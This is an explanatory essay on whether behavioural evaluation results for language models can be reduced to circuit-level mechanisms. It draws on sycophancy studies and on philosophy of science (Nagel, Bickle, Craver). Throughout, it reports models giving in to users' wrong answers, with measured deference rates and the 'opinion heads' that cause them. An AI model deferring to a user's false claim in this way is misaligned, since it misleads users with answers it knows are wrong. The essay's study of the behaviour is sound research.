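# Choosing the level at which to explain an AI model's behaviour: can behavioural results be reduced to mechanisms?

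## What are the levels at which a model's behaviour can be explained?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Researchers study its behaviour in two ways. They can run behavioural evaluations, which are tests that record the model's outputs or actions under set conditions without looking inside it. They can also do mechanistic interpretability, the study of the parts and operations inside the network that produce those outputs. Both methods are often applied to the same behaviour. For example, researchers may find through testing that a model agrees with users' false claims on some share of questions, and find components inside the network that cause the agreement. This raises the question of whether a good enough account of the components would make every other explanation of the test result redundant.

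The level of an explanation is how fine-grained it is and what vocabulary it uses. An explanation of a model's behaviour can describe anything from single numbers inside the network to tendencies of the whole system.

### What a behavioural evaluation measures

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, treats the model as a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). A behavioural evaluation uses only the pairs (x, f(x)) for a finite set of test inputs. It is fast and takes little work, since the evaluator only has to run the model and compare its answers with reference answers. But it cannot distinguish two models that give the same outputs on the test set, even if one relies on features of the problem that also work on other inputs and the other relies on a brittle shortcut.

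Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim. They measure it by asking a question twice, once plainly and once with the user backing a particular answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions and four frontier models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. In one comparison, Claude Opus 5 switched to the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. For half of the questions in that comparison, the model had first answered wrongly and the user then suggested the right answer, so the figures measure how easily a user can change the model's answer in general, and only partly how often the model accepts an error.

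A percentage of this kind is a behavioural result. It is also the explanandum, the thing that an explanation has to account for.

### What a circuit explanation claims

Explanations from inside the network use a few technical terms. Weights are numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights and a particular input. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, text goes in as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes through a stack of layers. Each token's position has a running total, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. An attention head is a component that moves information from some token positions to another.

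A feature is a pattern of activations that represents some property of the input or of the planned output. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for features as directions in the space of activations, each spread over many neurons.

A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out a computation. A circuit explanation of a behaviour is the claim that such a set causes it. If the claim is right, removing the circuit should weaken the behaviour. Ideally, the circuit should also reproduce the behaviour on its own when activations in the rest of the network are replaced with those from an uninformative run.

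Researchers test these claims with a handful of methods. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to the deferring model in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weights model. In one example, the model correctly picks option D, helium, when it sees the question alone, but picks B, hydrogen, when the user says they believe the answer is B. They kept only questions on which the model switched from the correct answer to the user's wrong one.

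Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from the same place in another run, and records how the output changes. Chen and colleagues copied activations from the plain run into the run with the opinion, one layer at a time, at the position of the last token, where the answer comes out. Let Δ be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the user's answer. The effect of a patch is then

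(Δ patched − Δ opinion) / (Δ plain − Δ opinion),

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original preference. The effect began to rise around layer 12 of 32. For comparison they built a prompt with no opinion in it, in which two options had swapped letters, so that the correct answer had a new letter. There the same kind of patch did almost nothing before layer 17. The user's opinion, it seems, reaches the last position several layers before the model fetches an answer. When they patched single heads, they found one group in the earlier layers that mattered only if the prompt contained an opinion, and another group, in the later layers, that mattered in both cases. They called these "opinion heads" and "answer retrieval heads".

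Probing trains a simple classifier to read some property off the activations. Probes on the opinion heads could recover the answer the user had named but were much worse at recovering the correct one. A successful probe shows only that information is present, so the patching results matter because they also suggest that the network uses it.

Ablation removes a component or blanks out its output to see what the model does without it. In Llama, ablating a few opinion heads removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions and barely changed accuracy on the plain questions. In two models of similar size from Mistral and Google, the signal was spread over more heads.

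Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations or subtracting it. Shapira and colleagues tried it as a remedy for sycophancy in two small open models, alongside system prompts that warned against deferring to the user. These remedies lowered agreement with the user, but they also made the models less willing to accept the same answer from a source described as reliable.

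### Two senses of "level"

The word "level" has more than one meaning in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In 1982, David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, proposed that anyone studying an information-processing system should ask what problem it solves and why, what representations and steps it uses to solve the problem, and how physical material carries out those steps. He called these the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels. For example, a cash register solves the problem of addition, which suits shopping because the total should not depend on the order of the items. It might add digit by digit and carry, using either gears or a chip. A complete answer at one level does not settle the questions at the other two.

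Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. Their computational level starts from the training objective, which is mostly to predict the next token. That alone explains some odd results. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. This explanation doesn't refer to any part of the network. Their algorithmic level covers inferences about a model's representations and processes from its behaviour, such as its pattern of errors. They place circuits and activation patching at the implementation level, which is debatable, because a circuit sets out steps and could equally count as an algorithm, with "implementation" kept for the chips that run the model.

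Levels of organisation, by contrast, rank parts by size. A neuron is smaller than most features, a circuit connects many features or heads, and the whole model contains the circuit. The top level is the model together with its tools. This level matters for the deferring model too, since Shapira and colleagues included a condition in which the model calls a lookup tool and the tool returns a wrong answer. Models followed these wrong answers especially often, and a description of the network alone leaves out the source of the error.

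All of Marr's questions apply to a part of any size, as well as to the whole model. For a single opinion head, we can ask what it computes (which answer the user favours, made available at the last position), by what steps, and on what hardware. "Low level" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean an explanation in terms of small parts, or an explanation of how something is physically done that leaves out what it is for. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, add that a researcher also chooses how much detail to ignore. They treat this level of abstraction as independent of both physical scale and Marr-style levels of explanation.

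They also complain that interpretability researchers tend to choose a level only because earlier studies used it. Many looked for meaning in single neurons, then moved to directions when neurons turned out to be a poor fit. A related complaint is that researchers often stop once they have located a component that affects the behaviour. For Vilas and colleagues, describing a mechanism also requires explaining what the component does and how it works with the others. The study of the opinion heads partly meets that standard, since it describes what each group of heads does and the order in which the groups act.

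Explanations of language models can also differ in ways other than the size of the part they describe, such as how far they are meant to generalise. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), classifies them by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies this scheme to work on in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and on grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

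### Four explanations of the deferring model

Why, then, did the model say hydrogen? There are at least four answers.

One answer lists activations. On this prompt, the residual streams at layer 12 had particular values, and given the weights, those values lead to B. This is a complete account of the single run, because the weights and a full set of activations at one layer determine everything the later layers compute. But it covers only one prompt, and the list for the next prompt will be different.

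Another explanation describes the circuit. The opinion heads write the user's choice into the last position, and the answer retrieval heads then fetch hydrogen instead of helium. This covers many prompts, but not every case that people call sycophancy. When the user only asked "Are you sure?" without naming an answer, Chen and colleagues found that just 4 of the 10 most influential early heads were the same. Some of the others seemed to suppress the original correct answer. Whether this counts against the circuit explanation depends on whether giving in to an opinion and giving in to bare doubt are the same behaviour.

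A third explanation is that the model represents the user's opinion and that this representation biases its answer. Unlike the circuit explanation, it does not specify which heads represent the opinion. The best evidence for it comes from a test in which the user described the wrong answer without using its letter or any of its words. Hydrogen, for example, was described as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Of the 10 most influential early heads, 8 were the same as before. The heads seem to carry something like the content of the opinion, since they were evidently not just copying the letter B.

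Finally, one can explain the behaviour by saying that the model as a whole has a disposition to defer. This explanation is the closest to what an evaluation measures, but researchers disagree about what the disposition is. The usual view is that training on human ratings rewards agreement, so the model in effect seeks the user's approval. Shapira and colleagues think the model is instead too ready to revise its answers in response to anything in the prompt. In their tests, the same false claim changed the models' answers far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Telling the model that only a private grader would see its answer barely changed the effect of the user's claim. In each of two small models, they also chose 1,000 weights out of billions, based only on their part in sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models then deferred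 less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. These results are evidence against approval as the main cause, though the user still has some influence, since an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

Researchers found the circuit in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the same heads, or similar ones, account for the figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The four explanations apply to the same kind of behaviour, but researchers have not yet established all four for a single model.

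A circuit that explained the model's deference would not compete with a disposition that explained it, or at least not in the ordinary way. In *Levels of Explanation*, Robertson and Wilson (2024) treat levels as classes of answers to "why" questions, and observe that answers at the same level tend to exclude each other while answers at different levels need not. A lightning strike competes with a discarded match to explain a bushfire, but not with climate change, because the strike explains the fire at the level of weather and climate change explains it at the level of climate. Similarly, approval-seeking and updating too readily compete as the main source of the deference, and the circuit would compete with a claim that some other set of heads carries the opinion, but the circuit and the disposition can both be real.

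Some philosophers would rather drop talk of levels and speak only of scale and composition, and Robertson and Wilson allow for this. But changing the vocabulary doesn't solve the puzzle about the deferring model. If all four explanations are true, that still doesn't settle which of them explains the result of the evaluation. And someone with the weights and enough computing power could work out the model's answer to every question in the test, with and without the user's opinion, and never mention opinions or deference. They might well conclude that the higher explanations are just convenient shorthand. Whether that follows depends on what it takes to reduce one explanation to another. Ernest Nagel and John Bickle, whose accounts matter most here, define reduction differently.

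## What does it take to reduce one explanation to another?

One thing reduces to another, roughly, if it is nothing over and above the other. Philosophers have disagreed about what would show this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the oldest modern answer to Rudolf Carnap, who held that anyone claiming a reduction had to be able to translate every statement about the one thing into statements about the other. Such translation looks hopeless for language models, because people who say that a model gave in to a user don't mean anything about attention heads, which most of them have never heard of.

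Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, thought that reduction requires deriving the higher-level explanation from the lower-level one, rather than translating it. John Bickle, a philosopher of neuroscience, came to think that the right kind of experiment is enough. They also disagree about what happens to the higher-level explanation after it has been reduced.

### Nagel's two conditions

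In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel defined reduction as the explanation of a theory, or of a set of experimental laws, by another theory, usually one developed for a different subject. He called the theory being explained the secondary science and the theory that explains it the primary science.

Some reductions need no new vocabulary. Galileo's laws of falling bodies became part of Newton's mechanics, and both use distance, time and acceleration. Nagel thought cases like this caused little confusion, and he spent the chapter on cases where the secondary science has terms the primary science lacks. Thermodynamics has temperature, while mechanics has only terms like mass, position and velocity. He imagined someone who learns what temperature is by using a mercury thermometer and later reads that the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its molecules, although no single molecule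 has a temperature. This person may wonder whether the difference between hot and cold is real. Nagel thought such worries come from misunderstanding what a reduction does.

Deference, like temperature, is a property of a whole system. The model defers to users, but it makes no sense to ask whether one of its weights does.

When the science being reduced (the secondary science) uses terms that the reducing science (the primary science) lacks, a reduction has to meet two formal conditions. Connectability requires assumptions, which philosophers now call bridge laws, that link each of those terms to terms in the primary science. Derivability requires that the laws of the secondary science follow logically from the primary theory together with the bridge laws.

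### The gas law, line by line

Nagel's main example is the law of ideal gases,

pV = NkT,

where p is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the absolute temperature and k a fixed number called Boltzmann's constant. Experimenters found the relation between pressure, volume and temperature by measuring gases, and they didn't need to assume anything about molecules.

The kinetic theory of gases starts from the molecules instead. Suppose that N tiny, perfectly elastic molecules, each of mass m, fly around in a cubic box with sides of length L and exert no forces on each other except when they collide. Let v_x be the speed of one molecule towards one of the walls.

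1. Each time the molecule bounces off the wall, its momentum changes by 2mv_x.
2. Before it hits the same wall again it has to cross the box and come back, a distance of 2L, which takes a time of 2L/v_x. Its average force on the wall is therefore 2mv_x divided by 2L/v_x, or mv_x²/L.
3. Pressure is force divided by area, and the wall has an area of L². So the molecule contributes mv_x²/L³ to the pressure, which is mv_x²/V.
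4. The molecules have no preferred direction, so the average of v_x² is a third of the average of v², the square of the full speed. Adding up all N molecules gives pV = Nm⟨v²⟩/3, where the angle brackets stand for an average. Course notes from the University of Illinois reach the same equation.
5. The mean kinetic energy of a molecule is Ē = ½m⟨v²⟩, so m⟨v²⟩ = 2Ē, and

pV = (2/3)NĒ.

This looks a lot like the gas law, but it doesn't contain T, and no amount of logic will produce a statement about temperature from premises that don't mention it. The bridge law fills the gap:

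Ē = (3/2)kT.

Put this into the previous equation and the result is pV = (2/3)N × (3/2)kT = NkT.

The reduction now depends on the bridge law. This law can't be true just because of what the words mean, since people used the word "temperature" correctly without knowing anything about molecular energy. It could be a convention that physicists adopt to measure molecular energy with a thermometer, or a factual hypothesis, which they can test if they can measure that energy another way. Anderson explains in *The Reduction of Theories*, a set of course slides on Nagel's chapter, that Nagel accepted both of the last two readings and thought the choice depended on how someone presents the reduction. LibreTexts' physics textbook chapter *Ideal Gas* also warns students against taking the equation as a definition of temperature.

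Another problem is that the algebra works in both directions. pV = (2/3)NĒ also follows from pV = NkT and the bridge law, so the derivation alone doesn't show which theory explains the other. Nagel had some informal conditions that help here. Scientists should have independent evidence for the primary theory, and the reduction should connect laws that had seemed separate or lead to new ones. The kinetic theory did well on this, since physicists derived other thermal laws from similar assumptions about molecules.

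Nagel did not think that a reduction abolishes the thing it explains. If physiologists found the exact conditions under which headaches occur, he wrote, this would explain headaches without showing that they are illusory. He also thought that whether one thing reduces to another can change over time. As Anderson notes, thermodynamics reduces to nineteenth-century mechanics but not to eighteenth-century mechanics. If Nagel is right, a claim that deference does or does not reduce to circuits is a claim about researchers' current theories, and its truth could change as those theories change.

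### When the derived law is only nearly the old one

Paul Feyerabend objected in 1962 that even the textbook examples fail Nagel's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* illustrates the objection with Galileo's law that a body falling near the earth's surface has constant acceleration. According to Newton, the acceleration depends on the distance to the earth's centre, so it increases slightly as the body falls. Over a fall of 100 metres the increase is about 0.003%, too small for Galileo to have noticed. But a valid derivation from true premises can't end in a false law, however small the error, so Newton's theory implies only an approximation to Galileo's law.

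Nagel replied in 1970 that the auxiliary assumptions of the derivation can include approximations. Feyerabend also argued that terms change meaning when they move from one theory to another, which would undermine the bridge laws as well, but Nagel rejected this too.

Kenneth Schaffner, another philosopher of science, had suggested a different repair in 1967, in which scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory. The corrected version should make better predictions than the original in almost all cases, and should explain why the original was wrong and why it worked as well as it did. In Schaffner's example from optics, the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld used Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism to modify Fresnel's older laws of how light reflects and refracts, and the modified laws give nearly the same numbers. The corrected version must still resemble the original closely. Schaffner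 called this resemblance a "strong analogy", but the term doesn't settle how close it has to be, which is hard to say in general.

Nagel still has defenders, such as Van Riel (2011), who argues in *Nagelian Reduction beyond the Nagel Model* that the official model, with its emphasis on formal deduction, conflicts with the more careful remarks Nagel made while developing it. Some philosophers had complained that it is unclear what it means to explain a theory, rather than the phenomena it is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Van Riel replies that for Nagel, explaining the old theory means using the new one to explain the phenomena that the old one dealt with.

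Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend a version close to Schaffner's. Scientists first narrow down the primary theory with auxiliary assumptions, as the kinetic theorist does by assuming tiny elastic molecules. They then apply the bridge laws and arrive at a corrected form of the old law. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues think that the usual objections either disappear on closer inspection or are open philosophical questions that don't refute the model. They think this even of multiple realisation, in which different lower-level mechanisms produce the same higher-level state, though many philosophers have considered it fatal to bridge laws.

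### Deriving a deference rate

The corrected version of Nagel's model is more useful for an evaluation score, because nobody expects a short description of a circuit to predict every answer correctly. The score is the share of test prompts on which the model defers to the user. Deriving it requires a description of the circuit, the kinds of test prompts and their proportions, and a rule for which outputs count as deferring.

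The rule for deciding whether the model defers serves as a bridge law. In a multiple-choice test, the rule can simply be that the model defers if it answers correctly when given the question alone but picks the user's wrong answer when given the user's opinion. This is close to a convention. If the model writes a free-text answer and a human or another model judges whether it gave in, the rule also includes the factual claim that the judge's labels correspond to what the researchers mean by deferring.

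Someone with the weights and enough computing power could work out every answer without mentioning deference, but they would still need this rule. They would have only a long list of letters. To get a deference rate from it, they would have to sort the answers into those that count as deferring and those that don't, which takes a rule containing the term they hoped to do without, "deference".

They might reply that the list is all the data, and that predicting it is enough. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim defended something like this in 1956. On their view, one theory reduces another if it explains every observation the other can and also predicts more from less. The usual objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this standard requires no connection between the structures of the two theories, so the new theory can't show why the old one was successful. Likewise,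 a full simulation of the network predicts each answer but doesn't show why "the model gives in to users" summarised the answers so well. The simulation also probably doesn't predict more from less, since it uses billions of numbers.

A circuit description could do better, but to derive a rate from it we would need to know how strongly the opinion heads in Llama push the answer towards the user's choice, as well as which heads they are and what they do. Let Δ again be the right answer's lead over the user's answer, here on the plain question, and let u be the amount by which the opinion heads cut that lead when the user gives an opinion. If this effect simply adds to everything else, and if we ignore the other options, the model should defer whenever u is greater than Δ. With u = 3, for example, it defers when Δ = 2 but keeps the right answer when Δ = 5. The derived rate is the share of test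 prompts on which Δ is positive and u exceeds it.

This is a toy example, and the derivation is interesting only if researchers can get u from something simpler than a full run of the network, such as how confidently the user states the opinion. Chen and colleagues weren't trying to predict a rate, and they couldn't have got one from their sample, which contained only questions on which the model had switched.

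Any such description will get some prompts wrong, and it's possible to say how much damage this does to the derived rate. Suppose that the test has n prompts. For prompt i, let d_i be 1 if the model really defers and 0 if it doesn't, and let c_i be 1 if the circuit description implies that it defers and 0 otherwise. The true rate R is the average of the d_i, and the derived rate C is the average of the c_i. Let e be the share of prompts on which the circuit description and the model get different classifications. Then

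|C − R| = |Σ(c_i − d_i)| / n ≤ Σ|c_i − d_i| / n = e.

Each misclassified prompt moves the derived rate up or down by 1/n, and errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the derived rate is wrong by at most e. For example, if the derived rate is 60% and e is 8%, the true rate is between 52% and 68%. It reaches one of those ends only if all the errors go the same way. If the description wrongly predicts deference on 5% of the prompts and wrongly predicts resistance on 3%, the true rate is 58%.

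The same argument holds if the model picks its answers partly at random. In that case, c_i and d_i are probabilities, and e is the average gap between them.

A small e guarantees an accurate rate, but the rate can also be accurate when e is large. Suppose that the derived rate and the measured rate are both exactly 60%. The description could still have wrongly predicted deference on 40% of all prompts and wrongly predicted resistance on another 40%, which would make it right about only one prompt in five. Because matching totals are weak evidence, anyone who claims to have derived an evaluation score should compare the two classifications prompt by prompt.

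To measure e, researchers have to run the model on the prompts, which also gives them the true rate. It is therefore unclear why they would need to derive that rate.

One answer is that they can estimate e on a sample and then use the description on prompts they haven't run. But if they find an e of 8% on 400 randomly chosen prompts, the real figure could easily be as high as 11%. The mix of prompts also affects e. Suppose a tenth of the prompts only ask "Are you sure?", and the circuit description misclassifies half of those but only 3.3% of the rest. Then e is 8% overall, but it would be about 27% in a new test where half of the prompts only ask "Are you sure?" These figures are invented too, but the mix could matter in practice, because bare doubt seems to work partly through different heads in Llama.

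The other answer is that a derivation can show when the old description is safe to use. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicists can use general relativity to explain why Newton's theory was so successful, and this also justifies still using Newton's theory under certain conditions. Similarly, if a derivation of the deference rate showed that the rate depends on, say, the model's confidence in its original answer, evaluators would know not to expect the same rate on much easier or much harder questions.

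Schaffner's idea of a corrected theory also applies here. A model might sometimes change its answer just because the prompt got longer, and happen to pick the user's choice. The evaluation counts this as deference, although the opinion heads didn't cause it. A derivation from the circuit would give a somewhat lower rate than the measured one and would also explain the difference. It would then be reasonable to attribute part of the gap to errors in the score, not just to the circuit description.

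### Bickle's change of mind

John Bickle's first account was fairly close to Schaffner's. *Psychoneural Reduction: The New Wave* (1998) developed ideas from Clifford Hooker and Paul Churchland, who thought that scientists reduce an old theory by building an image of it inside the new one, using only the new theory's vocabulary, and then comparing the image with the original. If the match is good, as it was when optics was reduced to electromagnetism, the reduction is smooth and the things the old theory described turn out to be real. If the match is poor, scientists drop the old theory's terms, as they dropped phlogiston once they could explain burning by oxygen. Most cases fall between these two.

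PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, describes this approach as a continuum from strong to weak reduction that "advertises no bridge laws". Some critics, however, doubted that Bickle had got rid of them. To judge how well the image matches the original, someone has to decide which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other, and that looks a lot like writing down bridge laws. Ronald Endicott argued on similar grounds that the new wave collapses into the older models.

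By the time of *Philosophy and Neuroscience: A Ruthlessly Reductive Account* (2003), Bickle had a quite different approach. He thought philosophers should stop inventing models of reduction and look at what working neuroscientists count as a reduction. He found a standard kind of experiment in laboratories that study the molecular basis of memory. Researchers intervene on cells or molecules, then track the animal's behaviour with a test psychologists already accept as a measure of the capacity in question. When this works, Bickle says, the researchers have reduced the capacity to the molecular mechanism. He calls this "ruthless" because it skips the levels between molecules and behaviour.

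### CREB and long-term memory

Bickle's main example in a 2006 paper was social memory in mice. An adult mouse will sniff and follow an unfamiliar juvenile, but it spends less time doing so when they meet again if it remembers the juvenile. In an experiment published in 2000, Kogan, Frankland and Silva put adult mice with a juvenile for two minutes, then reintroduced the same juvenile after various delays. Normal mice that lived in groups still recognised it a week later.

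The researchers then tested mice with a mutation that disrupts CREB, a protein that switches genes on and off inside neurons. Neuroscientists thought that the genes CREB controls helped to make changes in the connections between neurons last. If so, mice without working CREB should be able to form a memory but not keep it. As predicted, the mutant mice recognised the juvenile after half an hour but not after a day. Long-term recognition also failed in normal mice given a drug that blocked the production of new proteins.

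The mutants' intact short-term memory suggests that they could smell the juvenile and were interested in it, so the mutation hadn't just made them bad at the test.

Bickle doesn't think one experiment of this kind is enough. He, Anthony Landreth and Alcino Silva, whose laboratory ran the study, have argued that a molecular explanation needs support from several kinds of evidence. Reducing the molecule's activity should impair the behaviour, and increasing it should strengthen or trigger the behaviour. Researchers should also observe, without intervening, that the molecule's activity and the behaviour are correlated, and check that these findings fit with what else they know. The mutant mice provide the first kind of evidence. Josselyn and colleagues provided some of the second kind in 2001, when they used a virus to raise the level of CREB in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in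 fear. Rats normally form only a weak long-term memory if all their fear training takes place in one short session, but the rats with extra CREB formed a strong one.

Bickle concludes from cases like this that once scientists have the molecular explanation, the psychological explanation stops being an explanation in its own right. Researchers still need it to guide discovery, both to decide where to intervene and to design a behavioural test. But he thinks the causes are all in the molecules, together with the anatomy that carries signals from the neurons to the muscles.

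Bickle's standard for reduction is much lower than Nagel's. Nagel requires two explicit bodies of statements, bridge laws to connect them and a valid derivation. Bickle requires none of these. He doesn't need to derive how many seconds a mutant mouse will spend sniffing a juvenile, only to show that changing the molecule changes the sniffing in the expected way. Yet Bickle concludes that the psychological explanation is now redundant, whereas Nagel thought that headaches and temperature remain just as real after they are reduced.

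It is odd that the weaker relation should have the stronger consequence, and the CREB experiment doesn't seem to support it. The interesting finding is that the mice lost long-term memory but kept short-term memory. Without those two psychological categories, the experiment shows only that some mice sniffed for longer than others. Bickle can answer that this is the guiding role he allows for psychology. But the categories are also part of the statement of what the molecule explains, and it isn't clear how one could discard them afterwards and keep the explanation.

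### Mechanisms with several levels

Carl Craver, a philosopher who works on explanation in neuroscience, drew a different conclusion from much the same research. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007) he describes how a mouse learns to find its way in a pool of water. The mouse navigates partly because its hippocampus forms a map of the surroundings. The hippocampus forms the map partly because connections between its neurons grow stronger with use, an effect called long-term potentiation. The connections grow stronger partly because of NMDA receptors, molecules on the surface of the receiving neuron that respond to a chemical signal.

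Each item in this series is a working part of the one before it. A map exists only when a great many neurons have the right connections to each other, so no single receptor or connection contains one. That organisation is as much a part of the explanation as the molecules are. On Craver's view, an experiment that changes a molecule and tracks behaviour is valuable because it shows that the bottom of the series matters to the top, but it doesn't show that the middle is dispensable. No single level provides the real explanation.

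*The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations* (Molina Marchese, 2026) argues that mechanistic explanations work only if they identify a type of phenomenon with a type of mechanism, and that anyone who accepts such identities has accepted reduction, whatever they call it. This may be right, but it doesn't help Bickle much, because if spatial memory is identical to anything in Craver's example, it is identical to the whole organised mechanism, not to what the receptors do.

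### Doubts about the experiments

David Parker, a neurophysiologist, makes the more practical objection that experiments of the kind Bickle relies on can easily mislead and, even when they don't, often fail to explain the behaviour.

His simplest example is muscle, which contracts through the action of two proteins, actin and myosin. Their activity accompanies movement, blocking them stops movement, and triggering them in the right pattern produces it. They also fit with everything else biologists know. So they meet all the requirements for a molecular explanation of behaviour, but describing them does little to explain why an animal hopped instead of walking.

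Reduction is harder in neural circuits. Removing a neuron may have no visible effect because another one takes over its job, and researchers may then wrongly conclude that the removed neuron was never involved. Parker simulated a circuit of just four neurons, one of which inhibited an output neuron. Without feedback, increasing the inhibiting neuron's activity reduced the output, as expected. With a single feedback connection, the same increase made the output swing up and down. In another version, changing the inhibiting neuron's activity didn't change the output, although the neuron was still inhibiting the output neuron.

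Parker also reviews the memory experiments. Mice that lacked CaMKII, another molecule that neuroscientists have linked to long-term potentiation, were jumpy and tried frantically to avoid human touch, and their synapses were abnormal in at least one other way. When researchers disabled the fyn gene, long-term potentiation and spatial learning both suffered, but the mice's hippocampus had also developed abnormally. In both cases, it's hard to say that the intervention affected memory through the one process the researchers were interested in.

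The best-known example of a successful reduction is learning in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which can learn to pull in its gill when touched. Eric Kandel traced this learning to changes in the connections between sensory neurons and motor neurons, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2000. Later estimates of how much of the reflex goes through those connections range from about 25% to 55%. In 1984 Hawkins and Kandel suggested that combinations of the same basic processes could also produce more complex learning. One form is second-order conditioning, in which an animal first learns that one signal predicts a shock and then that another signal predicts the first. A related effect is blocking, in which an animal that already has a reliable signal for the shock learns little about a new signal presented alongside the first. Bickle treated this proposal as a complete explanation, although Hawkins and Kandel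 themselves called parts of it speculative. When Buonomano and colleagues simulated the proposed circuit in 1990, it could produce second-order conditioning or blocking, depending on how they set one neuron's threshold, but not both with the same settings.

I think Parker could fairly call that last result the most damaging, because it has nothing to do with sloppy interventions.

The components were real, and changing them did change what the animal learned. The problem was in the step from the components to the behaviour, and it was noticed only when someone tried to derive the behaviour from the components. Parker's general point is similar. If changing x changes y, then y depends on x, but an explanation should also show how, and in a circuit, the answer involves everything between x and y. He doesn't conclude that molecules are irrelevant. Genetics is a good comparison, because genetic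 counsellors still talk about dominant and recessive traits decades after biologists learned the structure of DNA.

### A Bickle-style reduction of deference

By Bickle's standard, researchers may already have reduced deference in Llama, or come close. Chen and colleagues' ablation of the opinion heads is the kind of intervention he asks for. The model's intact accuracy on the plain questions, like the mutant mice's intact short-term memory, suggests that the intervention didn't just cause general damage. The probes that recovered the user's answer from these heads count as observation without intervention. Researchers could supply the remaining kind of evidence by copying the heads' activity from a run with an opinion into a run without one, and checking whether the model abandons a correct answer.

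Neural networks are in some ways much better suited to this approach than brains. A researcher can switch off exactly one head, leave everything else unchanged and run the same prompt again. Feedback is also less of a problem. When a transformer computes a single token, information only moves forward through the layers, so loops like those in Parker's simulation can arise only when the model takes its own earlier words as input.

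His other worries still apply. Where many heads share the signal, as in the Mistral and Google models, ablating a few of them might have little effect even if all of them carry the user's opinion. Interventions on networks can also have side effects. When Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero, the models' openness to correction changed as well as their deference. A Bickle-style reduction requires only that changing the weights changes the behaviour, so by that standard both deference and openness to correction reduce to these weights. The intervention doesn't settle which better describes what the weights do.

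An intervention of this kind also doesn't account for the size of the score. Suppose a model defers on 60% of prompts, and ablating its opinion heads reduces this to 10% (again, invented figures). The heads clearly contribute to the deference, but the ablation doesn't show why the rate was 60% rather than 35%, because that also depends on how strongly the model favoured its original answers and which questions the evaluators chose. This may not matter to someone who only wants the model to defer less. But to claim that the circuit explains the 60%, researchers would have to derive that figure from the circuit and the prompts, and report how many individual prompts the derivation got wrong.

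## How much measured behaviour have circuits explained?

Chen and colleagues didn't try to derive a score from the opinion heads, but other researchers have quantified how much of a behaviour their own mechanisms account for. Their figures are hard to compare because the researchers were trying to explain different kinds of thing.

Some circuits explain one output, such as why a model completed a particular sentence with "Austin". Others explain a narrow task, a set of very similar prompts whose right answers all follow one rule. A broad evaluation combines questions on many subjects, and a model may reach its answers in different ways, so explaining the model's score takes more work than explaining one output or a narrow task.

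### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), an early and much-studied attempt, looked at how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a lead of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

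The circuit roughly lists the names so far, crosses out any that appears twice and outputs the one that is left. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has come up before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output. Four other groups bring the circuit to 26 heads. The heads in one of these groups lower the right answer's score, perhaps because this reduces the training loss when the model is wrong.

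Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only what one head sends to chosen later components. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, which have no right answer. If Mary's lead dropped, the connection mattered. They also checked that the name movers copy names. When they simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among the head's five most promoted tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

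To measure how well the circuit works alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. Let F(M) be the average lead in the whole model and F(C) the average lead with only the circuit intact. The share recovered is

1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M) = 1 − 0.46/3.56 ≈ 87%.

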